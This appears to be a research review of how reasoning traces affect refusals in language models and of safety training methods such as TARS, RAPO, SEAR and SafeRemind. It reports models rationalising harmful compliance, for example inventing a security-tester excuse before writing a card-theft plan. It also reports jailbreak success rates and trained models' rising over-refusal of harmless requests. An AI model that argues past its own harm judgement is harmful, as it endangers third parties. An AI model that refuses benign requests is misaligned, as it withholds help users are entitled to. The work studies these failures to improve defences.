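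About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of responses continued from that point reached the same outcome, so the model was still arguing about a question that was already settled. When a switch did affect the outcome, the effect was in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. These models therefore seem to deliberate, but only rarely.

The test probably understates the effect of the text. With 100 responses from each cut, it can reliably detect only changes of at least about 20 percentage points when the outcome is close to even, and several smaller changes in one trace could add up. All three labellers agreed on only 64.4% of sentences, and a switch that exists only because of a labelling error would have no effect on the answer.

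### Different traces from the same prompt

Comparing several traces from the same prompt is another way to test whether the trace matters. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) did this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five traces per prompt and five responses per trace, then used the StrongREJECT grader to score each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, fixing the trace would make little difference to the spread of scores.

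| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this reduction comes from comparing groups of 25 responses with groups of five. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time whatever the trace contains. Then 77% of the groups of five would contain no harmful answer, and the average standard deviation would fall by more than 40%. The smaller groups could therefore explain much of the reduction in the other three models, but not the reduction of 93%.

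Individual prompts give stronger evidence. When the researchers asked R1-8B to teach somebody how to commit identity theft, three of its five traces led to refusal in all ten further responses, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. The prompt was the same each time, so the trace must have determined whether the model refused.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome settled. They selected 32 prompts like this one for R1-8B and another 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after every sentence and, from each cut, had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. The results became consistent early with R1-8B, often after a single sentence, but gradually over the whole trace with GPT-OSS-20B.

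Small differences in R1-8B's opening sentence reversed the outcome. When the trace began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average score over 15 attempts was 0. When the model began by trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, the average was 0.98. With the same two openings, R1-7B scored 0.13 and 1.00.

The published examples for five other prompts follow a similar pattern. Openings that describe a user asking for something mostly lead to refusal. Those that begin the task in the first person usually score higher, though their scores vary widely.

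Both R1 models learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that the models inherited these associations from it, but they did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself. GPT-OSS-20B's decisions may form more slowly because it had reinforcement learning and training in OpenAI's safety policy, but its larger size could also explain the difference.

### How far the two studies agree

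The two sets of results sound contradictory, since one suggests that thinking rarely matters and the other that it can determine the outcome. Much of the conflict disappears once the sources of variation are separate. If Q is a prompt's refusal rate over all its traces and q is the rate for one trace, then

4Q(1 − Q) = mean of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q between traces

The left side measures how uncertain the outcome is when only the prompt is known. The first term on the right, which Ri and colleagues measured, is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known. The last term measures how much the outcome depends on which trace the model writes.

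For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, the left side equals 1. If half its traces always lead to refusal and the other half never do, the trace fully determines the outcome, so the first term on the right is 0 and the last is 1. If each trace leads to refusal half the time, the trace has no effect on the outcome, so the first term is 1 and the last is 0. The low continuation variance that Ri and colleagues found rules out the second case for most prompts. It is consistent with the first case, but also with every trace leading to the same outcome.

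Together, the studies suggest that most prompts in these test sets get the same outcome whichever trace the model writes, and usually even if it writes none. On a minority of prompts, the trace determines the outcome. In R1-8B, it often does so in the first sentence, and later sentences seldom reverse the result. The early part of a trace can therefore cause the outcome even if the rest has almost no effect.

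*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models on a range of tasks. The models often moved from changeable guesses to a stable answer in one step, well before the trace ended. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

The remaining disagreement is about GPT-OSS-20B, whose outcomes settled gradually in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test but mostly within the first fifth of the trace in Ri and colleagues' test. The choice of prompts could explain this, since Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with divided outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were still completely undecided after the first fifth and the rest were settled, the average continuation variance would be only about 0.1.

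### Models that argue themselves into helping

Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 often identified a risk and then found reasons to disregard it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied how this arises in models whose reasoning training covered only harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, and afterwards they did so for between 60% and 95%.

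The prompts made harmful requests directly, with no jailbreak or justification. When the small reasoning model s1.1-7B was asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, its trace first identified this as a serious crime. The trace then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and the model wrote the plan. In more than 85% of such cases, the model's trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the models could still recognise harm when asked directly whether the prompts were safe, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

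To test whether the excuses have an effect, Yong and Bach identified two directions in s1.1-7B's internal state, one associated with compliance and one with the perceived harmfulness of a request. Over 102 examples, a sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The researchers then kept the preceding text the same and regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse. The new sentences changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the harmfulness score by 0.1.

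This is good evidence that individual sentences in the middle of a trace can change the model's internal state. It doesn't show directly that they change the answer, because the comparison measured internal scores, not refusals. In a separate test, the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. The outcome could therefore still be changed at that point, at least by directly altering the model's internal state.

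Excuses are only part of the explanation, because an excuse is neither necessary for a harmful answer nor enough to produce one. They appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. After the researchers added safety examples to the training, most harmful answers disappeared, but about 37% of the new model's safe responses still had an excuse in the trace.

The reasoning training had also made the model more inclined to comply before it began to think. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B's compliance score was strongly positive, while the underlying model's was strongly negative. The excuse seems to strengthen a tendency the model already has. The change before thinking fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that turning thinking off restored only about a third of the refusals that the larger s1.1-32B had lost.

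### Shortcuts in the reasoning

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning-induced misalignment as a rise in harmful answers caused by strengthening a model's reasoning, either by switching thinking on or by training. Switching thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1%. The researchers attribute much of the problem to reasoning that saves effort, such as seeking confirmation of a first idea without checking it, relying on familiar patterns, or following only part of an instruction.

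They tested this by starting the trace with a sentence that committed the model to one of these shortcuts. Across eight models, the rate of harmful answers was on average about 10% higher than when the sentence told the model to avoid the shortcut. As with R1-8B, the opening of the trace affected what followed.

To separate the effect of shortcuts from that of length, Yan and colleagues trained the same eight models on solutions to school mathematics problems that contained the shortcuts, and on solutions of similar length without them. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 15 percentage points on average with the shortcuts and by about 2 points without them. Results varied widely, and Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose by 29 points even without the shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini edited the solutions, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

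A further control rules out exposure to mathematical text as the main cause. When the researchers trained models only to copy passages from the problems, the rate of harmful answers fell by 0.05 points, whereas training on the reasoning raised it by 5.27 points. These experiments concern what a model learns from other people's reasoning, so they are less direct evidence about how long it should think about a particular request.

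Yan and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's internal states. Harmful and harmless requests produced clearly different states whether or not the model was thinking. Refusals and compliant responses were easy to tell apart with thinking off, but their signals overlapped inside the reasoning trace with thinking on. The researchers averaged over the tokens in the trace, which could hide a brief signal, but the result resembles the mid-trace dip that Ri and colleagues found.

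With thinking off, some of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, focused on the empty space between the thinking markers. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random ones. This could help explain why an empty thinking block made the R1 models in Jiang and colleagues' tests much safer, although Yan and colleagues studied a different model.

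### Signals that change late in the trace

There is some evidence that the decisive change comes at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it to every token of the reasoning trace. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose early, stayed high while the model was thinking, and fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call a refusal cliff. Models with better safety training had little or no cliff.

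A high probe score before the cliff may mean only that the model has identified the request as harmful, rather than that it remains on course to refuse until the last moment, because the probe's examples of refusals all came from harmful prompts and its examples of compliance all came from ordinary conversations. Yan and colleagues' results support this reading, since harmfulness could still be detected inside the trace when refusal could not. Ri and colleagues largely avoided the problem by testing their probes on harmful and benign prompts separately.

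The end of the trace still affects whether the model refuses. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that pushed the refusal score down at the cliff, and disabling 3% of the model's heads brought attack success rates below 10%. A model may therefore recognise harm throughout its reasoning but fail to use that recognition when it begins to answer, much as the shallow Ouro models could detect harmful requests but did not refuse them.

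In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, throughout the traces of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, whether the final answer would be harmful or, in mathematics, wrong. Harmfulness was predictable after fewer tokens. Predictions of it stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while those for mathematics were still improving after 4,000.

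The order reverses when the same results are measured by share of the trace instead of number of tokens. Predictions for mathematics were close to their best after about 5% of the trace, while predictions for harmfulness kept improving as the trace continued. The researchers explain that their mathematics traces vary sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens covers very different shares of them. For example, 1,000 tokens is half of a 2,000-token trace but a twelfth of a 12,000-token one.

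Trace length may also help explain the reversal. Where the first 5% of a trace ends depends on the trace's full length, so a cut at that point can reveal how long the trace will be. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to follow longer traces, and a classifier could use this clue. The early peak for mathematics was also low. A basic version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, compared with an average of 0.925 for harmfulness.

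The study therefore doesn't show that models settle safety questions earlier than mathematical ones. For harmfulness, later parts of the trace continued to add information about the answer, which suggests that not everything is settled at the first token. The features that best predicted harm described where the probe's signal ended up, while those for mathematics described how much it fluctuated.

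### Does an early signal make thinking useless?

A probe's success doesn't show what information it is detecting. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several possible answers and examined its internal state just before it mentioned a wrong one. A probe trained to identify the option the model was about to mention was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer didn't become easy to detect until just before the model wrote it.

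Han and colleagues found a different pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions. The final answer was easier to read with a probe than the next option the model would mention. The two tests used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

Ri and colleagues' probe works at the first thinking token, usually long before the answer, so it can't simply be detecting the first words of a refusal. It could be detecting how the model is about to open its trace. Refusal is likely if the model is about to describe the request as somebody's question, and compliance is likely if it is about to take up the task itself. The early signal and the causal effect of the opening sentence would then be evidence of the same event. Researchers could test this conjecture by checking how well the probe predicts the wording of that sentence.

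Early signals of a decision can also cause it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then altered the model's internal state along the direction the probe had found. This reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often justified the new decision. Ri and colleagues read the corresponding signal for refusals but did not alter it, so their probe results can't show that it controls the outcome.

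The strongest reason not to dismiss thinking is that its effect depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models' answers to general-knowledge questions could be read from the start of the trace, whereas models needed the reasoning to answer harder questions. Safety judgements may follow the same pattern. Most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts are jailbreaks that contain the whole request, so a model may be able to judge many of them as soon as it has read them.

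Unlike the usual test prompts, Fu and colleagues' requests required the model to piece together the harmful aim, and higher reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-20B far safer on them. Even if part of that gain reflects a greater tendency to refuse, an effect this large is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning merely completes an earlier decision. Applying the first-token probe to these requests would be a good test. If it predicted refusals much less well there, the early signal would mainly reflect how easy the usual test prompts are to judge.

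An early decision can also be a good one. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a method that moves the safety decision ahead of the reasoning. The resulting models refused most harmful requests and relatively few benign ones. Deciding early on requests that a model can judge from reading them could save computation for requests that are harder to judge.

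## Training models to think more about requests that are hard to judge

Ordinary reasoning training does little to teach a model to reserve its thinking for hard safety judgements, because it mostly rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code. Several research groups have tried to fix this by changing the training prompts, rewards or example traces. They report large safety gains, but when other researchers retested some of the methods, many of the gains came with a sharp rise in wrongful refusals.

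### How TARS works

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a method from July 2025. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model that did not write reasoning traces.

1. They trained it lightly to imitate reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four traces and answers for each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model made three passes through about 3,600 of them at a low learning rate.
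2. They put together 2,000 new prompts. Some were harmful, some were ordinary instructions, and some were harmless requests that look harmful, which the researchers call ambiguous.
3. They used reinforcement learning with eight attempts at each prompt, and scored harmful and harmless prompts differently.

For a harmful prompt, an automated moderation tool rates the harm in the answer from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the rating, so an answer rated 0.7 gets 0.3. For other prompts, a reward model scores how helpful the answer is. In either case, the reward is 0 if the model doesn't mark its reasoning trace properly. The reward doesn't depend on the trace's length, so the model has to learn which prompts get a higher reward with more thinking.

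The imitation stage is light because reinforcement learning can only choose among the attempts the model makes. When the researchers trained for six passes at a higher learning rate, the attempts became less varied and the final models balanced safety and helpfulness less well.

### Why harmful prompts alone made the reasoning collapse

In early runs, the researchers used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

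Training can teach a model to stop reasoning about harmful requests because it can earn the full reward without reasoning. If the prompt asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a bare "I'm sorry", a blank reply and the remark that cocktails are sweet can all earn full marks. In mathematics, by contrast, a model that skips the reasoning usually gets the answer wrong. Suppose seven of eight attempts refuse immediately and earn a reward of 1, while one reasons at length and gives a partial answer that earns 0.4. By the formula that DeepSeek used for R1, each refusal has an advantage of 0.38 and the long attempt has one of −2.65, so training strongly discourages the long attempt. Once all eight attempts refuse immediately, every advantage is zero and the reward does nothing to restore the reasoning.

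Harmless prompts prevent this collapse because refusing them gets a low reward, so the model has to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones. The researchers tried mixtures with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. Models trained on a larger share of harmful prompts were safer, but they refused more often and wrote shorter traces. Adding harmless requests that look harmful reduced refusals without making the models less safe.

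### Where the trained model thinks longest

The researchers measured the length of traces and answers on SORRY-Bench, using a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Type of request | Average thinking tokens | Average answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

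This pattern is desirable, since a request for hate speech is usually easier to judge than a request for medical or legal advice. But from the first row to the last, traces became 1.6 times as long, while answers became 3.7 times as long. The model may have thought longer about advice because it was preparing a longer answer, not because the request was harder to judge. Comparing only refusals, or only answers of similar length, would be a better test. The table also has no figures for the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show that TARS caused the pattern.

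Stronger evidence that the reasoning was useful comes from a second model, which the researchers trained with the same prompts and rewards but no reasoning traces. TARS achieved a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. But the benefit may not come entirely from thinking at the time of the request. In the TARS model, the internal states for attack prompts and harmless prompts were further apart before any thinking began. Training on reasoning may have improved the model's initial representation of a request, which would fit the early refusal signal that Ri and colleagues found.

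### A theorem about safety reasoning

Wei and colleagues published RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) in February 2026. Their token counts had suggested that safety reasoning fails to keep up as attacks become more complex. They support this idea with a theorem that the number of safety-reasoning steps a model needs grows at least in proportion to the complexity of the attack.

In the theorem, a jailbreak prompt mixes one harmful aim with k harmless elements, such as a role-play setting or a piece of code. A plain version of the harmful request would get a refusal score of δ, a number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses only when the score is at least δ. The harmless elements dilute the score:

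score without reasoning = δ ÷ (k + 1)

Each step of safety reasoning identifies the harmful aim and makes the model react to it more strongly. If η measures how much each step affects the model, then after t steps

score = (δ + t × η × (1 − δ)) ÷ (k + 1)

The score reaches δ when

t ≥ k × δ ÷ (η × (1 − δ))

When δ and η are both 0.5, the model needs two steps for each harmless element. A prompt with three harmless elements starts at a score of 0.125 and needs six steps to reach 0.5.

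The proof uses a simplified attention layer with parameters chosen by hand, and it assumes that the harmful aim and the harmless elements have nothing in common. Its most important assumption is that every safety step has already found the harmful aim and judged it correctly, but finding the aim is usually the hard part when a request is disguised. The steps also don't have to differ, so in the proof, repeating "this is harmful" six times works as well as six separate arguments.

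The theorem also covers only harmful prompts. Under the same rules, mistaken safety reasoning causes over-refusal. For example, if a harmless prompt has four elements, each reasoning step that wrongly labels one of them as harmful adds 0.125 to the score, so four such steps are enough for a refusal. The theorem is therefore an argument for more correct safety reasoning, but it gives no reason to expect that longer reasoning will be correct.

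### Rewarding detail that matches the risk

RAPO first trains a model to begin each trace with a separate paragraph about safety, whose length depends on the complexity of the prompt. Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards. The first is +1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The second is +1 if the safety paragraph has the right amount of detail for the prompt, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it contains anything other than safety analysis.

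A copy of the original model acts as the judge. Its instructions call for two to four sentences at the lowest level of complexity, five to eight at the middle level and more than eight above that. Because the judge also uses prompt length to assess complexity, a model can earn much of this reward by writing more about longer prompts.

Wei and colleagues report large improvements on WildJailbreak. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on WildJailbreak and over-refusal rates (ORR) on the harmless prompts in *XSTest*.

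| Model | ASR before | ASR after | ORR before | ORR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 68.7% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 15.8% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 9.6% |

Matching detail to risk seems to explain only a small part of the safety improvement. When the researchers tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen3-1.7B, the first stage reduced the ASR from 70.9% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 34.4% with only the matching reward, 22.3% with only the reward for the right decision, and 15.8% with both. Yet at the end of training, the judge rated only 22% of this model's safety paragraphs as having the right amount of detail and 76% as too short.

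### An independent retest

Ri and colleagues retrained four models with RAPO and five other methods, and tested them on harder prompts. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe traces, STAR-1 uses 1,000 traces based on written policies, and SafeKey also trains the model to produce the key sentence that turns a trace towards safety. R1-ACT teaches a model to assess harm explicitly, and STAIR trains it to prefer the safer of several lines of reasoning. The table shows the results for two models. A model that refused at random would get a sum of 100%.

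| Method | Qwen3-8B ASR | ORR | Sum | GPT-OSS-20B ASR | ORR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.9% | 6.0% | 92.9% | 26.5% | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 69.7% | 44.0% | 67.5% | 111.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 52.3% | 71.1% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 84.3% | 71.0% | 19.4% | 90.4% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 86.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% | 86.5% |
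| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% | 101.3% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 99.1% | 26.4% | 68.6% | 95.0% |

On Qwen3-8B, every method reduced harmful answers and greatly increased wrongful refusals. Ri and colleagues conclude that such training mostly makes models more inclined to refuse. RAPO did somewhat better than this suggests, since the sum of its harmful-answer and wrongful-refusal rates fell by 23 points on Qwen3-8B and by 24 on Olmo-3-7B-Think.

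A lower sum can still come partly from a greater tendency to refuse, because the sum is always close to 100% for a model that answers nearly everything. Signal detection theory can roughly separate this effect from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It assumes that a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses above some threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If Qwen3-8B had only lowered its threshold until it refused 35.0% of benign prompts, its ASR would have fallen from 86.9% to about 48%, compared with 34.7% for RAPO. On this estimate, about three-quarters of the improvement came from refusing more and a quarter from telling the prompts apart better.

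RAPO made the other two models worse overall. The sum for Phi-4-Reasoning rose from 85.8% to 108.8%, and GPT-OSS-20B also ended up worse than random. Ri and colleagues had to adapt the method to these models because they format their traces differently from Qwen3, which may explain the poor results. GPT-OSS-20B also started with strong safety training, which further training could undo. STAR-1 made it much more likely to answer requests of every kind, and its ASR rose from 26.5% to 71.7%.

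None of the methods consistently made the reasoning more influential. Models trained on their own traces switched less often between refusing and complying, and fewer of their switches affected the answer. Models trained on other models' traces made about as many influential switches as before. Ri and colleagues call for training that rewards real deliberation. One way would be to reward a trace only when it leads to a better decision than the model makes without thinking, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

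### Why the results for RAPO differ

For Qwen3-8B, RAPO brought the ASR down to 7.4% in Wei and colleagues' test and to 34.7% in the retest. The difference in prompts can't explain the whole gap. The retest used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set about threats to national security and public safety. Even if the retrained model had answered every FORTRESS prompt harmfully, its ASR on WildJailbreak would have been about 18%.

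Differences in grading probably explain more of the gap between the two studies. Before any retraining, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak was 62.3% in Wei and colleagues' study and 85.7% in Ri and colleagues'. Wei and colleagues used a classifier that checks for the harmful behaviour a prompt asks for. Ri and colleagues had four classifiers vote on whether the answer was a refusal, so a vague or useless answer could count as compliance. Wei and colleagues' grader also read the reasoning trace, which should have raised their ASRs, if anything.

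Ri and colleagues also ran only three rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with ten for Wei and colleagues, so the retested model may have been undertrained. Scoring both versions with both graders would show how much each difference matters.

The studies' over-refusal results agree more than they seem to. *XSTest* is easy for Qwen3-8B, which originally refused about 1% of its safe prompts in both studies. The model's over-refusal rate rose twelvefold in Wei and colleagues' test, from 0.8% to 9.6%, and about sixfold in the retest, from 6.0% to 35.0%. A large relative increase on an easy set can look harmless because the final rate is still below 10%.

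Ri and colleagues did not retest TARS, but Wei and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 35.3% on WildJailbreak and an over-refusal rate of 8.0% on XSTest. However, they trained it on RAPO's prompts instead of TARS's own mix of prompts, which is a central part of the method.

### What safety reasoning should contain

Length matters less if the reasoning is faulty. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models on DeepSeek-R1's responses to jailbreak prompts. The training set excluded any response with an unsafe reasoning trace or answer, but the average attack success rate (ASR) still fell only from 59% to 41%.

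The researchers had OpenAI's o3 search the training traces for faults. Some traces missed the harm, hesitated over the harmful request itself, added dangerous details, or contradicted the final answer. The fifth fault, weak vacillation, mattered most. In it, the model firmly rejects the harmful request but wavers over whether to still play the character that the jailbreak describes. The filter did not flag this as unsafe, so the share of traces with this fault doubled from 33% to 66% after filtering.

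Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of weak vacillation by training R1-7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing every other fault from the examples did not reduce the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced it from 45% to 21%. Training on a trace can therefore make a model less safe even when the trace itself seems safe.

The researchers then compared several kinds of training trace. For the firm version, they told R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately and not consider other ways to help. GPT-4o wrote the short traces, as well as template traces that check a request against eight categories of harm. The version without reasoning paired an empty thinking block with one fixed refusal. These are averages over the four models:

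| Traces in the safety training | ASR | ORR | Score in mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59% | 2% | 65 |
| R1's ordinary traces | 41% | 2% | 64 |
| R1's firm traces | 6% | 8% | 63 |
| Short traces | 7% | 7% | 64 |
| Template traces | 4% | 9% | 64 |
| No reasoning | 32% | 5% | 56 |

The short and template traces worked about as well as the long, firm ones. The test used only 50 harmful questions, each asked plainly and with two kinds of attack, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The measured over-refusal rates may be too low, because the benign training examples and the benign test prompts both came from *XSTest*. The benign training examples were still essential for limiting over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues left them out for R1-7B, its attack success rate fell to between 1% and 2%, but its over-refusal rate rose as high as 55%. TARS had similarly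 led to blanket refusal when trained without harmless prompts.

Training on examples without reasoning gave very uneven results. R1-7B's attack success rate stayed at 63%, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 60% to 1%. Qwen3 already had a mode that begins with an empty thinking block, which may have helped it learn the pattern. If a model still starts thinking after this training, the examples haven't shown it how to refuse once it has started.

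Training on good reasoning traces may also fail to replace what a model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* reports that models trained on safety reasoning from larger models kept some unsafe behaviour from before that training. Many of the prompts that got an unsafe answer also got safe answers in more than half of eight attempts. The researchers therefore generated eight responses to each prompt and picked the one for which the model's internal state least resembled the original model's. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but it took eight times the computation and somewhat reduced accuracy on other tasks.

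### Reminders while the model is thinking

SafeRemind adds safety reasoning without any training. Kim and colleagues found that a model is unusually certain of its next word just before it questions whether a request is allowed. SafeRemind checks this certainty at the end of each line in the trace. If it is high enough, SafeRemind inserts a sentence prompting the model to think again about possible harm, by default at most once per trace.

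On HarmBench, the method raised R1-7B's share of safe responses from 45.0% to 90.5%. But it also raised refusals of benign prompts in *XSTest* from 4.4% to 19.2%. The refused prompts included factual questions, such as what kind of drug crack is. The researchers also put reminders in fixed places to test whether the timing of the reminders mattered.

| Place of the reminder | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts | Mathematics solved |
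|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 14.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Fixed place in the trace | 0.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 1.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Timed by certainty | 10.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The timing of the reminders clearly protected mathematical ability. It didn't clearly improve safety judgements, since putting a reminder in the answer gave a lower sum of the two error rates (24.6% against 29.2%). Inserting the same number of reminders at random points in the trace would be a fairer test of the trigger.

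In Ri and colleagues' retest, SafeRemind reduced the ASR and raised the ORR on all four models. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the ASR fell from 47.3% to 33.3%, but the ORR rose from 38.5% to 70.4%. Their version allowed up to three reminders and used a different trigger, so it may have intervened more often than the original. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind also reduced switches between refusal and compliance by more than 60%. The reminder is meant to make the model reconsider, but it seems to have made this model settle on refusing.

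### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar, who both also worked on TARS, argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) that current models often use reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a response they have already chosen. On 1,000 harmful prompts, four open-weight models rarely explored harmful ideas in their reasoning traces, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too.

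On harmful prompts, a training method called SEAR rewards the model for a harmful reasoning trace and a safe answer. In a published example about blackmail, the model begins to plan the crime in its trace, then stops and refuses. The idea is that a model that can start a dangerous line of thought and then stop doesn't have to refuse every request that looks risky. The reward for harm in the trace stops growing at a moderate level, and on harmless prompts the model is rewarded for helpfulness.

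The researchers first added the two rewards and applied the total to every token. The answers quickly became safe, but the traces grew increasingly harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. When the researchers trained only on attempts whose answers were not yet fully safe, the traces became less harmful, because harmful traces and harmful answers tend to occur together.

Kim and Kumar solved this by rewarding the trace and the answer separately. They calculated one advantage for the tokens in the trace and another for those in the answer. If an attempt has a usefully harmful trace but an unsafe answer, training makes the trace more likely and the answer less likely. A single combined reward would make both more likely or both less likely.

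The researchers combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score, the square root of the average of the two squared values. SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. The version with added rewards scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for its answer, as in TARS, scored 0.892. These gaps are modest but larger than they look, because a model that refused everything would score 0.71.

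SEAR was also the safest of the tested models when the researchers replaced the start of its trace with harmful reasoning. Its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.894 with added rewards and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. The moderation tool that graded this test had also supplied the safety rewards in training, which may favour SEAR. Another obvious drawback is that the method deliberately produces harmful traces that other people may be able to read.

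### Is a short check enough?

For most of the prompts in these studies, a short check seems to be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that short traces were about as safe as long ones, which mostly added speculation, such as whether the user was just curious, that rarely changed the verdict. Even the TARS model's longest traces averaged only 457 tokens. Ri and colleagues also tested starting the trace with "Let's think about safety first," which requires no training. This reduced Qwen3-8B's sum of error rates from 92.9% to 81.7%, about half the improvement from RAPO. It did not help GPT-OSS-20B, whose sum stayed at about 71%, and it left Phi-4-Reasoning worse than random.

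Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that a short check would work for every hard judgement. Their 50 test questions are plainly harmful, and the attacks mostly change how the question is presented. A model that ignores the presentation can judge such a request in a sentence or two. In Fu and colleagues' tests, where the harmful aim was scattered through a long text, GPT-OSS-20B was far safer when it reasoned for longer. A template for checking whether a request involves violence or self-harm is little use until the model has worked out what the request is for.

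For a question like the one about sleeping tablets, training would have to reward a clarifying question or an answer that is safe whether the request is harmless or harmful, not just longer reasoning. RAPO's judges reward only a refusal or a full answer. TARS scores helpfulness on a scale, but only for prompts that its researchers have already labelled harmless, so it never has to reward a good response to a request that could be harmless or harmful.

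## Choosing from outside the model which requests get more computation

Developers can't rely on a model to think longer about a disguised request, because it may not detect the disguise. They can instead use a separate system to allocate extra computation. A router reads each message and picks the model that will answer it. A safety classifier reads the conversation and blocks harmful content, and developers can run a classifier that needs more computation only when a lighter check finds something suspicious. Both approaches still depend on a lightweight step to identify which requests need care.

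### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that OpenAI would also use the router for safety. For example, if the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked.

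The company's reasons were that its reasoning models spend more time considering the context before they answer, and that they were trained with deliberative alignment, the training in safety policy that OpenAI first used on its o-series. In the company's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. Switching models therefore changes the training as well as the amount of thinking.

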